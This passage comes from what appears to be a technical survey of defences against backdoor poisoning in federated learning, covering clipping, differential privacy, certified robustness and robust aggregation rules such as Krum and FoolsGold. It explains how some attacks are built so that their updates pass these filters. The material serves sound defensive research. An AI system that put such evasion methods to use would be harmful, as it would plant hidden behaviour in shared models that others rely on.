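$$\varphi_t = 1 + (\varphi_{\max} - 1)\,e^{-k D_t}$$

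Here $D_t$ measures how unevenly the updates are spread around their average direction, and $k$ sets how quickly φ falls as $D_t$ grows. When the updates are similar, φ is close to its maximum and magnifies small differences, but it approaches 1 and has little effect when they vary a lot. As its starting point, FAROS uses the average of the few updates with the smallest total distance to all the others. It then keeps a fixed number of the updates closest to that average.

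The tests used 200 clients, 20 of them sampled per round, with moderately non-IID data. Against an edge-case attack on CIFAR-10, plain averaging gave an ASR of 63.7%, Scope 5.1% and FAROS 2.7%, but the text of *FAROS* gives 4.7% for the same test. For the edge-case attack on handwritten digits, the table gives 3.8% for FAROS and 16.1% for Scope, while the text gives 5.8% and 6.1%. The improvement over Scope could therefore be large or negligible. It is also in doubt because, in a separate test of the components, adaptive scaling and the new starting point each did worse than Scope against the edge-case attack when used alone.

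FAROS can also start from malicious updates, because it places the most trust in the updates with the smallest total distance to the others. Suppose that 4 of the 20 sampled clients are malicious and their updates are at distance 0.2 from each other, while all other pairs are at right angles (distance 1), which is roughly what Bagdasaryan and colleagues observed for honest updates. An honest update then has a total distance of 19 × 1 = 19 and a malicious one has 3 × 0.2 + 16 × 1 = 16.6, so FAROS would trust the malicious updates most. Honest updates may be more alike in practice, and scaling changes the distances, but the example shows how much the method depends on honest clients having something in common.

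*Defending the Edge* treats close similarity between clients as a warning sign. Its defence, FeRA (Federated Representative-Attention), looks for clients that are too consistent. A backdoor has to respond to the trigger reliably across rounds, and in the paper's experiments this made malicious models vary less than honest ones in how they represent images.

The server feeds 64 images to each client's model and to the global model, and records the activations just before the final classification. It then calculates how much the difference between the two models' activations varies from image to image. In one set of experiments, malicious clients showed 68% less variation than honest clients, on average, along the five main directions of variation.

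FeRA then applies two filters. The consistency filter flags a client only if all of the following hold:

- its variation is in the lower half for that round,
- its agreement with the global model is in the lower half,
- its similarity to its closest fellow client is in the top 40%.

The other filter flags clients whose variation is far above the median, to catch enlarged updates. The server multiplies flagged updates by 0.1 instead of discarding them, so an honest client flagged by mistake still contributes a little.

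In the same comparison of six attacks, the average ASR was 2.2% with FeRA and 15.1% with FLAME. FeRA's clean accuracy was 87.4%. The FeRA paper's abstract gives an average ASR of 1.67%, but that covers only Neurotoxin, a durability-enhanced attack, at three levels of non-IID data. On extremely non-IID data (α = 0.1), FeRA's average ASR over eight attacks rose to 7.6%, and one attack reached 18.7%.

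Both filters were necessary. An attack called Anticipate, which deliberately adds variation to its updates, had an attack success rate of 95.5% against the consistency filter alone. The other filter detected the added variation, and with both in place the success rate was 1.8%.

FeRA needs images on the server, which many defences try to avoid. In the main tests, these images came from the same dataset as the clients' images. Public images may be good enough, because the ASR for Neurotoxin rose only from 1.4% to 3.6% when the server used photographs from CIFAR-100, which has different classes.

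### When the assumptions fail

Filters that keep the majority need an honest majority in every round, which is a stricter condition than an honest majority overall. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server samples 10 at random, about one round in 40 will include at least five malicious clients. In FLAME's tests, the filter accepted every update when exactly half were malicious, and the defence failed when more than half were.

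Published experiments can easily miss this problem. When Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues varied the number of participants, they had 25 malicious clients and never sampled fewer than 60, so the malicious share couldn't reach half. *Defending the Edge* limits malicious clients to 40% of each round. A system that samples a few clients from a large population has no such limit, and one round with a malicious majority may be enough for a single-shot attack.

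Every filter also works only if malicious updates differ from honest ones in the feature it measures. An adaptive attacker can train an update to score normally on that feature while still planting the backdoor. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues criticise the whole field on this point, since most defences respond only to known attacks.

Measuring several features at once makes detection harder to evade, and *Defending the Edge* argues that no attacker can satisfy all of FeRA's measures and keep the backdoor effective. The Anticipate result supports this claim, though it is based on the attacks tried so far and has not been proved.

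Non-IID data make both assumptions less reliable, and a stricter filter then rejects more honest clients along with the malicious ones. This is a good reason to limit the damage from malicious updates that get past the filter, as FLAME does with clipping and noise, instead of relying on the filter to catch every one.

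## What do norm limits and added noise achieve?

Norm bounding limits what any single update can do to the model, whoever sent it. With a limit of S, the rule is:

$$\Delta_i \leftarrow \Delta_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{S}{\|\Delta_i\|}\right)$$

An update longer than S keeps its direction but ends up with length S.

Suppose ten clients with equal weights take part in a round. Nine honest clients send updates of norm 1, and one malicious client enlarges its update to norm 10. If the honest updates are at right angles to each other, their sum has norm √9 = 3, so together they contribute a vector of norm 0.3 to the average.

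| | No clipping | Clipping at S = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the malicious update | 10 | 1 |
| Distance it moves the model | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Distance the nine honest updates move it together | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The attacker moves the model more than three times as far as all the honest clients combined without clipping, but a third as far with it.

Clipping slows the attack down but doesn't identify the attacker, who can submit more malicious updates in later rounds. Thirty clipped updates, one per round and all pointing the same way, add up to a shift of 30 × 0.1 = 3, assuming honest training doesn't undo any of the shift between rounds. That is three times the shift the unclipped update produced in one round.

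### Choosing the limit

The simplest norm limit is a fixed number, which has to suit the model, the task and the local training settings. Honest updates usually get smaller as training converges, so a limit that fits the early rounds may be too loose later.

The limit can instead be set to the median norm of the round's updates, as FLAME does. If five updates have norms 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.4 and 9, the limit is 1.0. This limit needs no tuning and falls as the honest updates shrink. However, it shortens almost half of the updates even in a round without an attacker, and a majority of malicious clients can raise it.

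A tight limit reduces the influence of some honest clients more than others. A client with unusual data may well send a long update, because the current model fits its data badly. If its update has norm 4 and the limit is 1, the client loses three quarters of its influence, while a typical client with norm 1 loses nothing. This is milder than excluding the client, but the model still learns more slowly from the people it serves worst. The size of this effect is uncertain. *Attack of the Tails* measured the harm to clients with rare data under added noise and under Krum, but not under clipping.

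The server could also reject updates that exceed the norm limit instead of clipping them. An attacker who knows the limit will stay below it, so both rules affect that attacker equally, but clipping keeps a shortened version of an honest client's long update, while rejection discards it. Both rules require the server to know each update's norm, which is harder when the updates are encrypted.

### Does clipping stop a backdoor?

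Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested clipping on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters that records who wrote each one. Each of 3,383 writers was treated as a client with about 100 images of digits, and the server sampled 30 clients per round. The attacker knew the norm limit and wanted the model to classify 7s by 30 particular writers as 1s. In the main test of clipping, one malicious client took part in every round, which corresponds to 3.3% of all clients being malicious.

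In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates had norms below 2. A limit of 3 largely stopped the attack and had almost no effect on ordinary accuracy, but a limit of 5 was not enough. With 30 equally weighted clients, an update of norm 3 moves the model by 0.1 and one of norm 5 by 0.17, so a small difference in how far each update could move the model decided whether the attack worked. Sun and colleagues say they have no recipe for choosing the limit. Choosing between 3 and 5 would be hard in a real deployment, because both leave ordinary accuracy intact and the server can't measure the attack success rate.

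The frequency of the attack mattered too. The backdoor became much less effective when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious.

In this experiment, honest clients could also have correctly labelled examples of the 7s the attacker was targeting. Their training worked against the backdoor, so the attacker had to overcome its effect.

*Attack of the Tails: Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning* responded with edge-case attacks, which meet little such opposition. In its main tests, only the attacker had the rare examples, such as the aeroplanes labelled "truck". The norm limit was 2 for the image tasks and 1.5 for classifying the sentiment of tweets, and the attacker took part in one round out of ten. The backdoor survived clipping both when the attacker trained within the limit and when it only poisoned its data, without controlling the length of its update. The paper's tentative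 explanation is that the attacker plants part of the backdoor in each round it joins, as in the thirty-round example above.

The two results are compatible because clipping limits how fast the attacker can change the model, and a slow attack can still succeed if honest clients rarely correct the mistake. When *Attack of the Tails* gave honest clients half of the rare examples, correctly labelled, the attack became weaker but remained fairly strong.

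The attacker may not need to move the model far, either. *Attack of the Tails* proves this for fully connected networks, using adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small change that makes the model misclassify them. If such examples exist, and the inputs' activations in some layer meet a technical condition, a backdoored version of that layer exists within a limited distance:

$$\|W - W'\| \le a\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{s}$$

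Here $W$ and $W'$ are the layer's parameters without and with the backdoor, $a$ is the size of the change that fools the model, and $n$ is the number of backdoor inputs. $s$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of activations, which is larger when the layer represents different inputs more distinctly. If small changes can fool a model, a backdoored version with similar parameters may therefore exist. A norm limit makes the attacker take more rounds to reach that version but can't guarantee that they won't reach it.

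### What noise adds

A norm limit of 5 didn't stop the attack by itself, but when Sun and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to every parameter, the backdoor became less effective with little loss of ordinary accuracy. They describe 0.025 as the variance of the noise in the text but as its standard deviation in the figure. If 0.025 is the variance, the standard deviation is about 0.16, six times as large.

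It isn't obvious why noise helps, because it is too small along the attacker's direction to cancel the attack. Suppose a model has a million parameters and the noise added to each has a standard deviation of 0.001. The noise then has a total length of about 1, the same as the clipped update in the first example. But it is spread over a million directions, so it moves the model by only about 0.001 along the attacker's direction, compared with the attacker's 0.1 per round.

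A more plausible explanation is that noise slightly damages everything the model has learned. Honest clients repair the ordinary task in the next round, while only the attacker repairs the backdoor. *Attack of the Tails* reports that noise could stop the edge-case backdoor but also reduced ordinary accuracy. At higher noise levels, accuracy fell more on correctly labelled aeroplanes of the targeted airline than on ordinary images. This explanation would also account for that difference, because few clients have such photographs and can repair the damage.

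### Weak and full differential privacy

Clipping and adding noise are also the two steps of a standard method for differential privacy. In central differential privacy, the server performs both, and the guarantee covers a client's whole contribution. In the local version, each client clips and adds noise while it trains, and the guarantee usually covers individual training examples.

Weak and full differential privacy differ in how much noise they add and whether they track the total privacy loss. Each round reveals a little more about the clients. If the losses are simply added up, 300 rounds at ε = 1 give a total of ε = 300, which is too high to guarantee anything. Weak differential privacy allows this because its noise is meant only to disrupt backdoors. Full differential privacy adds more noise, tracks the total with a tighter calculation than simple addition, and stops training when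 the total reaches a set budget.

A full differential privacy guarantee also limits attackers. If ε is 3 for the whole of training, adding one client can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^3$, or about 20 (ignoring the small allowance δ). A backdoor that would appear with probability 1% without a malicious client can therefore appear with probability at most about 20% with one. With three malicious clients the factor is $e^9$, or about 8,100, so the guarantee no longer limits the probability of this backdoor.

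*Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) turns this argument into formal guarantees that hold for a limited number of malicious clients. More privacy gave a tighter guaranteed limit on what an attack could achieve. It didn't always increase the number of guaranteed predictions, because the extra noise also makes the model less useful.

Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020) compared these defences directly in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*. On EMNIST, the server sampled 1% of 2,400 clients per round, and the trigger was a single white pixel. On CIFAR-10, it sampled 10 of 100 clients, and the attacker wanted red cars labelled as cats. One malicious client took part in each of 300 rounds. The table gives percentages.

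| Defence | EMNIST, backdoor | EMNIST, ordinary accuracy | CIFAR-10, backdoor | CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 92 | 90 | 84 |
| Norm bounding | 7 (S = 3) or 37 (S = 5) | about 90 | 26 (S = 10) | little changed |
| Weak differential privacy | 16 | about 90 | 14 | little changed |
| Local, ε = 3 or 2.5 | 10 | 62 or 69 | 10 | 67 |
| Central, ε = 3 or 2.8 | 6 | 78 | 8 | 78 |
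| Central, ε = 8 or 6 | 38 | 83 | 48 | 82 |

In rows with two values of ε, the first is for EMNIST. The paper's text gives both 62% and 69% for the same local result.

Naseri and colleagues conclude that full differential privacy protects better than norm bounding and weak differential privacy. Their EMNIST figures support this only when the norm limit is 5. With a limit of 3, norm bounding reduces the backdoor's success rate to 7%, almost the same as central differential privacy, and keeps accuracy 12 points higher. On this task, the extra noise is worth the lost accuracy mainly to someone who wants the privacy. Full differential privacy has a larger advantage over norm bounding on CIFAR-10, but they report only one norm limit there.

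Word prediction was harder to protect. On Reddit comments, three backdoor sentences worked about 80% of the time without a defence, 60% to 70% with norm bounding and 39% to 50% with central differential privacy. Ordinary accuracy, which is low for this task anyway, was about 20% with norm bounding and 16% with central differential privacy.

More attackers also weaken these defences. When half of 100 EMNIST clients were malicious and all took part in every round, norm bounding reduced the backdoor's accuracy only from 98% to 47%. Weak differential privacy reduced it to 42%, but accuracy on the main task fell from 96% to 84%. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already found a similar trade-off for single-round attacks, where the limits and noise levels that made the backdoor ineffective also greatly reduced main-task accuracy.

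Local differential privacy also relies on clients to add the noise, and a malicious client can leave it out. Naseri and colleagues found that when only the honest clients added noise, the backdoor worked better than with no defence. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that privacy noise weakens a backdoor but can also hide the differences that a filter would use to recognise malicious updates.

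### A guarantee for single predictions

Experiments can show only that a defence resisted certain attacks. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, wanted a mathematical guarantee, called a certificate, against every attack up to a given size. Their method adds two steps to each training round:

1. After averaging, the server shrinks the global model's list of parameters to a maximum length ρ if it is longer.
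2. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter and sends out the noisy model. In the last round it skips the noise.

To classify an input, the server makes 1,000 noisy copies of the finished model and lets them vote. Suppose 700 copies label an image "7" and 200 label it "1". A thousand votes are only a sample, so the server allows for a margin of error, which is about 0.06 in the experiments. It treats the probability of "7" as at least 0.64 and that of "1" as at most 0.26. If the two ranges overlapped, it would give no answer. Otherwise it returns the winning label and a certified radius. When all R malicious clients behave identically, the formula for the radius simplifies to

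$$\text{RAD} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2}\,R\,L\,b}\,\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\left(1-(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B})^2\right)}{K}}$$

- $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two cautious probabilities, 0.64 and 0.26 in the example.
- $L$ measures how strongly a change in a training example can affect training.
- $b$ is the strength of each malicious client: its weight in the average, times the factor by which it enlarges its update, its number of local training steps, its learning rate and the poisoned share of its data.
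- $K$ is between 0 and 1 and reflects how far later honest rounds wear the attack away.

The certificate guarantees that the vote would have produced the same label if the malicious clients had trained on clean data. This holds, apart from a small chance of error in the sampling, under four conditions:

- All malicious clients attack once, in the same round.
- Their number and strength are no greater than the formula assumes.
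- The change they make to each poisoned training example is smaller than RAD.
- The model's loss function is convex and smooth, which is not true of ordinary neural networks.

The label may still be wrong, since even a clean model makes mistakes. Xie and colleagues therefore also report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs with a correct label and a radius of at least a given size.

If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white is a change of size 1, and adding a white 3 × 3 patch to a black background is a change of size 3. An image with a radius of 1.5 would be guaranteed against the single-pixel change but not the patch. The radius is also inversely proportional to the number of attackers, so with four attackers instead of one it would fall below 0.4 and no longer cover even the single pixel. A real server doesn't know the number or strength of the attackers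 and has to assume both.

The tests used logistic regression, a single-layer model, on handwritten characters and loan records. Calculating $L$ efficiently for general neural networks is an open problem. The value of $L$ in the tests covers only changes to the input. A backdoor attack usually changes the label as well, but Xie and colleagues left label changes out of their analysis.

In theory, the radius grows without limit as honest training continues, because each later round multiplies $K$ by the probability that a standard normal variable lies between −ρ/σ and ρ/σ. If ρ/σ is 2, this probability is 0.954, and $K$ is about 0.1 after 50 rounds. But σ would then be half the permitted length of the model. A logistic regression model for MNIST has 7,850 parameters, so the noise would be about 44 times as long as the model. With a usable amount of noise, the probability is practically 1, and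 extra rounds don't increase the largest radius.

More noise gives larger radii but lower accuracy, and the loss of accuracy can be large outside these simple models. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested CRFL against an attack called F3BA. Adding enough noise to stop the attack in most rounds reduced the model's ordinary accuracy by nearly half.

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) proposes a general method for certifying models against poisoned data. The method can combine several kinds of randomness and covers more complex attackers than earlier certificates did.

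### Certificates from separate models

In another type of certificate, the server divides the clients into groups, trains a separate model in each group and lets the models vote on every input. This needs no noise and no limit on the size of the attack, because a malicious client can corrupt only its own group's model, however it behaves. In the worst case, each of m malicious clients moves one vote from the right label to the runner-up, which reduces the right label's lead by 2m.

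Suppose 20 models vote on an image of a 7. Thirteen vote for 7, five for 9 and two for other digits. The lead is eight votes, so the result is safe against four malicious clients. They could at most force a tie at nine votes each, which the rule settles in favour of the lower digit, 7. Certified accuracy for m attackers is the share of test images with a lead of at least 2m.

Each model learns from only some of the clients, which is a problem if their data are non-IID. A model whose group has no examples of the digit 2 can't learn to recognise it, so with random grouping the certificates vary a lot depending on which clients are grouped together. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) therefore has every client train for one pass over its data, clusters the resulting updates to estimate which clients have similar data, and spreads similar clients across different groups. The paper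 reports that this tolerates nearly twice as many malicious clients as random grouping, in an extreme setting where different types of client have no classes in common.

Grouping clients by their updates might also let an attacker change which groups the honest clients join, by sending a misleading update in the clustering step. This would violate the assumption behind the calculation of 2m that a malicious client affects only its own group. Nakada and colleagues address this only partly, through tests with real attacks. Random assignment by client ID avoids this problem because it ignores the updates.

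## How do robust statistics replace the average?

The server still averages the updates when it uses clipping and noise, whereas in-aggregation defences replace the average. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that replacing it is necessary if attackers can send any update. When the server combines updates in a fixed weighted sum, such as an average, a single client that knows the other updates can choose its own to make the sum equal any vector it wants. Nine of the 17 defences in Dao and colleagues' benchmark are robust aggregation rules.

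### One parameter and seven clients

The two simplest rules treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter, and the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, define them for $m$ clients as

$$\text{median: } g_k = \operatorname{med}\{\Delta_{1,k}, \dots, \Delta_{m,k}\}, \qquad \text{trimmed mean: } g_k = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)m}\sum_{x \in U_k} x$$

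Here $\Delta_{i,k}$ is client $i$'s value for parameter $k$, and $U_k$ contains the values left after the server removes a fraction β from each end.

Suppose five honest clients send −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2 for one parameter, so that their mean and median are both 0. Two malicious clients want to push the parameter up. The table shows the result when both send 10 and when both send 0.2.

| Rule | Both send 10 | Both send 0.2 |
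|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.86 | 0.057 |
| Median | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Trimmed mean, two values removed from each end | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Trimmed mean, one value removed from each end | 2.04 | 0.08 |

The median of seven values is the fourth smallest. If two of the seven come from an attacker and lie above the five honest values, the median moves from the third honest value to the fourth, a shift of 0.1, however large the attacker's values are. The median therefore works very well against large outliers. But the attacker gets the same shift by sending 0.2 twice, a value that an honest client also sent. The mean moves by only 0.057 in that case, so a small, consistent push affects the median more than the mean, which suits a multi-shot attack.

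The spread of the honest values determines how far the median can move. If the honest values ranged from −2 to 2 instead, the same two clients could move the median to 1. The median therefore depends on the assumption that honest clients have similar data, which is the first of its assumptions to fail.

The trimmed mean can fail when the server doesn't know how many attackers there are. If the server removes one value from each end but faces two attackers, one of their 10s remains and the result is 2.04. The server could remove more values, but it would then discard more honest ones too.

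*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, describes an attack called A Little Is Enough that exploits this weakness of the median. The malicious clients keep their values within the normal spread of honest ones and still shift the median. The attack aims to make the whole model worse, but someone planting a backdoor can exploit the same weakness. *SoK* also reports that the median, Krum and the geometric median stop cruder attacks, such as sending random noise or reversing the sign of every update.

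### The geometric median

Taking a separate median for each parameter can mix values from different clients into a vector that nobody sent. The geometric median treats each update as a single point and looks for the place with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$\hat z = \arg\min_z \sum_i p_i\,\|z - \Delta_i\|$$

The average minimises the sum of squared distances to the updates, so an update far from the rest affects it strongly. The geometric median minimises the sum of the distances themselves, which makes it much less sensitive to how far away an update is. With one parameter and equal weights, it is the ordinary median.

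Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, use it in a method called RFA. No simple formula gives the geometric median, so RFA approaches it in steps:

1. The server makes a first guess.
2. It gives each update a weight proportional to $p_i$ divided by the update's distance from the guess, with a small minimum distance to avoid dividing by zero.
3. It takes the weighted average as the next guess, and repeats.

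In the example with two 10s, the guesses start at the plain average of 2.86, then fall to 1.38, 0.61 and 0.27 as they approach 0.1. Pillutla and colleagues found that three to five steps were usually enough, and used three in their experiments.

Each step of RFA is only a weighted average, so it can run under secure aggregation, unlike most rules in this class. The server sends its guess to the clients, each client calculates its own weight, and the server sees only the sums. This takes about three times as much communication as FedAvg. A malicious client could lie about its weight, but Pillutla and colleagues assume that every client follows the aggregation protocol, even one that poisons its data or sends a false update. They say that no rule built from secure averages can resist an attacker who breaks the protocol. A server that can read the updates avoids this problem by calculating the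 weights itself.

RFA doesn't need to know how many clients are malicious, as long as they hold less than half of the total weight. If they hold a share θ, the exact geometric median satisfies

$$\|\hat z - z\| \le \frac{2(1-\theta)}{1-2\theta}\,\max_{i \text{ honest}} \|\Delta_i - z\|$$

for any reference point $z$, such as the update the server would ideally apply. The factor is 2.25 when θ is 0.1, 3.5 when it is 0.3 and 11 when it is 0.45. The limit also grows with the distance to the most unusual honest update, so RFA, like the median, depends first on honest clients having similar data.

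Pillutla and colleagues tested RFA against two kinds of corruption. In the first, some devices trained on photographic negatives or reversed text, and in the second, some sent updates that turned the average into its opposite. FedAvg usually diverged in the second case, while RFA converged. With corrupted data, RFA did better than FedAvg for a linear model but about the same for neural networks. These tests show that RFA can protect ordinary accuracy, but none involved a backdoor.

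### Krum and Multi-Krum

Blanchard and colleagues take a different approach with Krum, which outputs one of the updates it received. For $n$ updates, of which the server expects at most $f$ to be malicious, each update gets the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ other updates closest to $\Delta_i$. Krum outputs the update with the lowest score. It ignores the more distant updates because attackers could otherwise send a few extreme ones to shift the centre of the whole group, and place another malicious update at the new centre.

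In the seven-client example, $f$ is 2 and each score uses the three nearest neighbours. If the attackers send 10, the honest values −0.1, 0 and 0.1 each score 0.06 and the malicious ones score more than 190, so Krum keeps one of those three honest values. If the attackers send 0.2, they and one honest client all have the same value. Each of the three scores 0 + 0 + 0.01 = 0.01, which is lower than any other score, so Krum outputs the attackers' value of 0.2, twice what the median gives.

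Krum also removes the dilution that averaging provides, because it uses one client's update as the whole result for the round. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) tested this with ten clients, one of them malicious. The malicious client trained its update both to meet the attacker's goal and to stay accurate on the main task. Krum chose that client's update in 26 of 40 rounds. The attack succeeded, and the global model still performed well on ordinary inputs.

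Multi-Krum averages several updates instead of keeping one, so some surveys treat it as a filter. In the original version, the server runs Krum, sets the chosen update aside, and repeats until it has $m$ updates to average. The guarantee requires $n - m > 2f + 2$, so with ten clients and two expected attackers the server can average at most three updates. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether a quicker version, which calculates the scores only once, has the same guarantee. Theorists are still studying Multi-Krum's robustness, as in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026).

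Krum and Multi-Krum both need a value for $f$, but even the correct value doesn't guarantee that they work. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) gave Multi-Krum the exact number of attackers and removed that many updates with the highest scores. It did especially badly on non-IID data, where it removed honest clients because their updates were spread out while the malicious ones were close together. For Krum and Multi-Krum too, the assumption that honest clients have similar data is therefore the one most likely to fail first in federated learning, even before the server misjudges $f$.

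### What the robustness theorems promise

These rules come with mathematical guarantees, usually called Byzantine robustness. A Byzantine client may send anything, whether because of a fault or because an attacker controls it. Roughly, the theorems guarantee that if the share of Byzantine clients stays below some limit, training still arrives at a good model, or at least stops near a point where no small change would improve it much.

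Yin and colleagues give one of the clearest versions. Each of $m$ clients has $n$ training examples, and a share α of the clients is Byzantine. For strongly convex losses, which have a single lowest point and curve upwards around it, no method can guarantee an error smaller than about

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

apart from constants, logarithms and the effect of the number of parameters. The trimmed mean achieves this rate. So does the median, provided each client has at least roughly as many examples as there are clients.

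Suppose a tenth of the clients are malicious and each client has 100 examples. The first term is 0.1/10 = 0.01. With 100 clients, the second term is also 0.01. With 10,000 clients, the second term falls to 0.001, but the first is still 0.01. Adding clients therefore doesn't reduce the attackers' effect if their share stays the same, but having more data on each client does.

The median and trimmed mean can become much less accurate as the number of parameters grows. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares rules under a weaker assumption, which limits only how much the gradients vary in any one direction. For a model with $d$ parameters, the error of these two rules can then be proportional to $\sqrt{\alpha d}$, while that of the best methods is proportional to $\sqrt{\alpha}$. With a million parameters, this is a factor of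 about 1,000. Intuitively, a shift of 0.1 looks harmless in any single parameter, but the same shift in all million parameters adds up to a vector of length 100.

### The assumptions behind them

Most of the guarantees assume that honest clients' data come from the same distribution. Blanchard and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both make this assumption. They also have each client send one gradient (the direction in which its error changes fastest) per round, whereas federated clients usually train for many steps. Pillutla and colleagues' proof that RFA converges covers only identically distributed data and a simple kind of regression.

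For Krum, Blanchard and colleagues need the honest gradients to be accurate:

$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \|g\|$$

Here $g$ is the true gradient, $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ is the typical distance of an honest client's estimate from it, and $\eta$ depends on the numbers of clients. If this holds and $n > 2f + 2$, the direction of Krum's output is, on average, less than 90 degrees from that of $g$.

With ten clients and two attackers, $\eta$ is 6, so a typical honest estimate must differ from the gradient by no more than a sixth of the gradient's length. That corresponds to a cosine distance of about 0.03 between two honest updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues observed honest updates almost at right angles, a distance of about 1, so the theorem, though correct, has little relevance to a system like theirs.

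The condition also becomes harder to meet as training goes on, because the true gradient shrinks while the noise in the estimates may not. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can then use this noise to influence the choice, so they guarantee only that the model reaches a region where the error is "almost flat". Many backdoor attacks begin at this stage. Dao and colleagues, for example, start theirs after the global model has converged.

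Some later theory drops the assumption of identical data. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) shows that a slightly changed version of Krum is robust with coefficient

$$\kappa = 6\left(1 + \frac{f}{n - 2f}\right)$$

This means that the squared distance between the output and the honest average is at most κ times the average squared distance of the honest updates from that average. In the seven-client example, κ is 10 and the honest values' average squared distance is 0.02, so the output may be up to √0.2, or about 0.45, from the honest average. The guarantee rules out a result of 10, but it allows any value an honest client sent, as well as some values outside the honest range of −0.2 to 0.2.

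As with clustering filters, the malicious share must stay below the limit in every round. Pillutla and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of all devices are corrupted, each round must include about 700 devices for their theorem to hold with 99% probability over 3.3 million rounds. Most backdoor experiments use only 10 to 100 clients per round.

### Why a backdoored model can satisfy the theorem

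Even if every assumption held, the theorems would not rule out a backdoor, because they bound the model's error only on the clients' ordinary data. If inputs with the trigger never occur in those data, a clean model and a backdoored one can have exactly the same error, so both can satisfy a guarantee of low error. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, for example, a model trained with Krum performed well and still did what the attacker wanted.

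A strongly convex loss is a partial exception. It has only one best model, so any model with a small enough error must have parameters close to the clean model's, which may leave too little room for a backdoor. Neural networks have many different sets of parameters with low error, and *Attack of the Tails* proved that a backdoored network can lie close to a clean one.

The median may also fail to stop an update that concentrates on the parameters the backdoor uses. Honest clients have little reason to change parameters that matter only for the trigger, so their updates to them may be small and scattered around zero. An attacker can therefore shift the median a little in each round, as with clipping.

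Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020) write in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* that, to their knowledge, the median, the geometric median and Krum were mainly meant to stop attacks on convergence, which a server can often notice anyway by checking accuracy. In their test on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, a tenth of the clients taught the model to label sandals marked with a plus sign as sneakers. The backdoor worked 100% of the time with both FedAvg and the median. On handwritten digits divided by writer, a backdoor worked 99.3% of the time with FedAvg and 82.3% with the median, while an unattacked model made the same mistake 21.1% of the time.

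Zhang and colleagues point out that most robust rules guarantee only that the result lies within a certain distance of the correct average. If that average is a short vector, as it tends to be late in training, a vector pointing the opposite way can also lie within that distance. Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee for Krum does cover direction, but only while their accuracy condition holds.

### FoolsGold: reducing the weight of similar clients

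Three other rules keep a weighted sum but calculate its weights, or the sign of each step, from the updates themselves. Fung and colleagues designed FoolsGold against sybils, which are fake clients that one attacker creates to gain influence. Krum trusts updates that are close together, whereas FoolsGold distrusts them. It works roughly as follows:

1. The server adds up each client's updates from all rounds so far, because two sybils' updates may differ in one round but tend to agree over many.
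2. It calculates the cosine similarity (1 minus the cosine distance) between each pair of totals, focusing on the output-layer parameters that most affect the prediction.
3. If a client resembles one that has an even closer match elsewhere, the server reduces the similarity it counts against the first client. This protects honest clients that happen to look a little like a sybil.
4. Each client's weight is 1 minus its highest remaining similarity. The server rescales the weights so that the largest is 1.
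5. A final formula pushes the weights towards the extremes. With the standard setting, anything below about 0.38 becomes 0 and anything above about 0.62 becomes 1.

Suppose two sybils have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.3 to an honest client. Step 3 reduces the honest client's similarity to 0.3 × 0.3/0.95, or about 0.09, which gives it a weight of 0.91, and rescaling raises that to 1. The sybils' weights are 0.05 before rescaling and about 0.06 after, and the last step sets them to 0.

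If two honest clients have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and a lone attacker has a similarity of 0.1 to both, the same calculation gives the honest clients a weight of 0 and the attacker a weight of 1. The first of FoolsGold's assumptions to fail is that honest clients are dissimilar, which is nearly the opposite of what Krum requires.

FoolsGold doesn't require an honest majority. In one test by Fung and colleagues, it prevented an attack by 990 sybils with only ten honest clients present. It did worst against a single malicious client, because there was no other attacker whose updates resembled that client's. Fung and colleagues therefore recommend combining it with a defence such as Multi-Krum that can handle a small number of attackers.

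Researchers disagree about how similar honest clients can be before FoolsGold fails. Fung and colleagues varied the overlap between clients' data, up to fully IID, and attacks by five sybils against ten honest clients succeeded less than 1% of the time. In Ozdayi and colleagues' IID test, the backdoor worked 100% of the time, and they report that FoolsGold gave all clients nearly the same weight. Differences between the attacks may explain the conflict. Fung and colleagues' sybils made up a third of the clients and relabelled all their images of one digit. Ozdayi and colleagues' attackers were only a tenth of the clients and poisoned half of one class, so most of their training data was ordinary.

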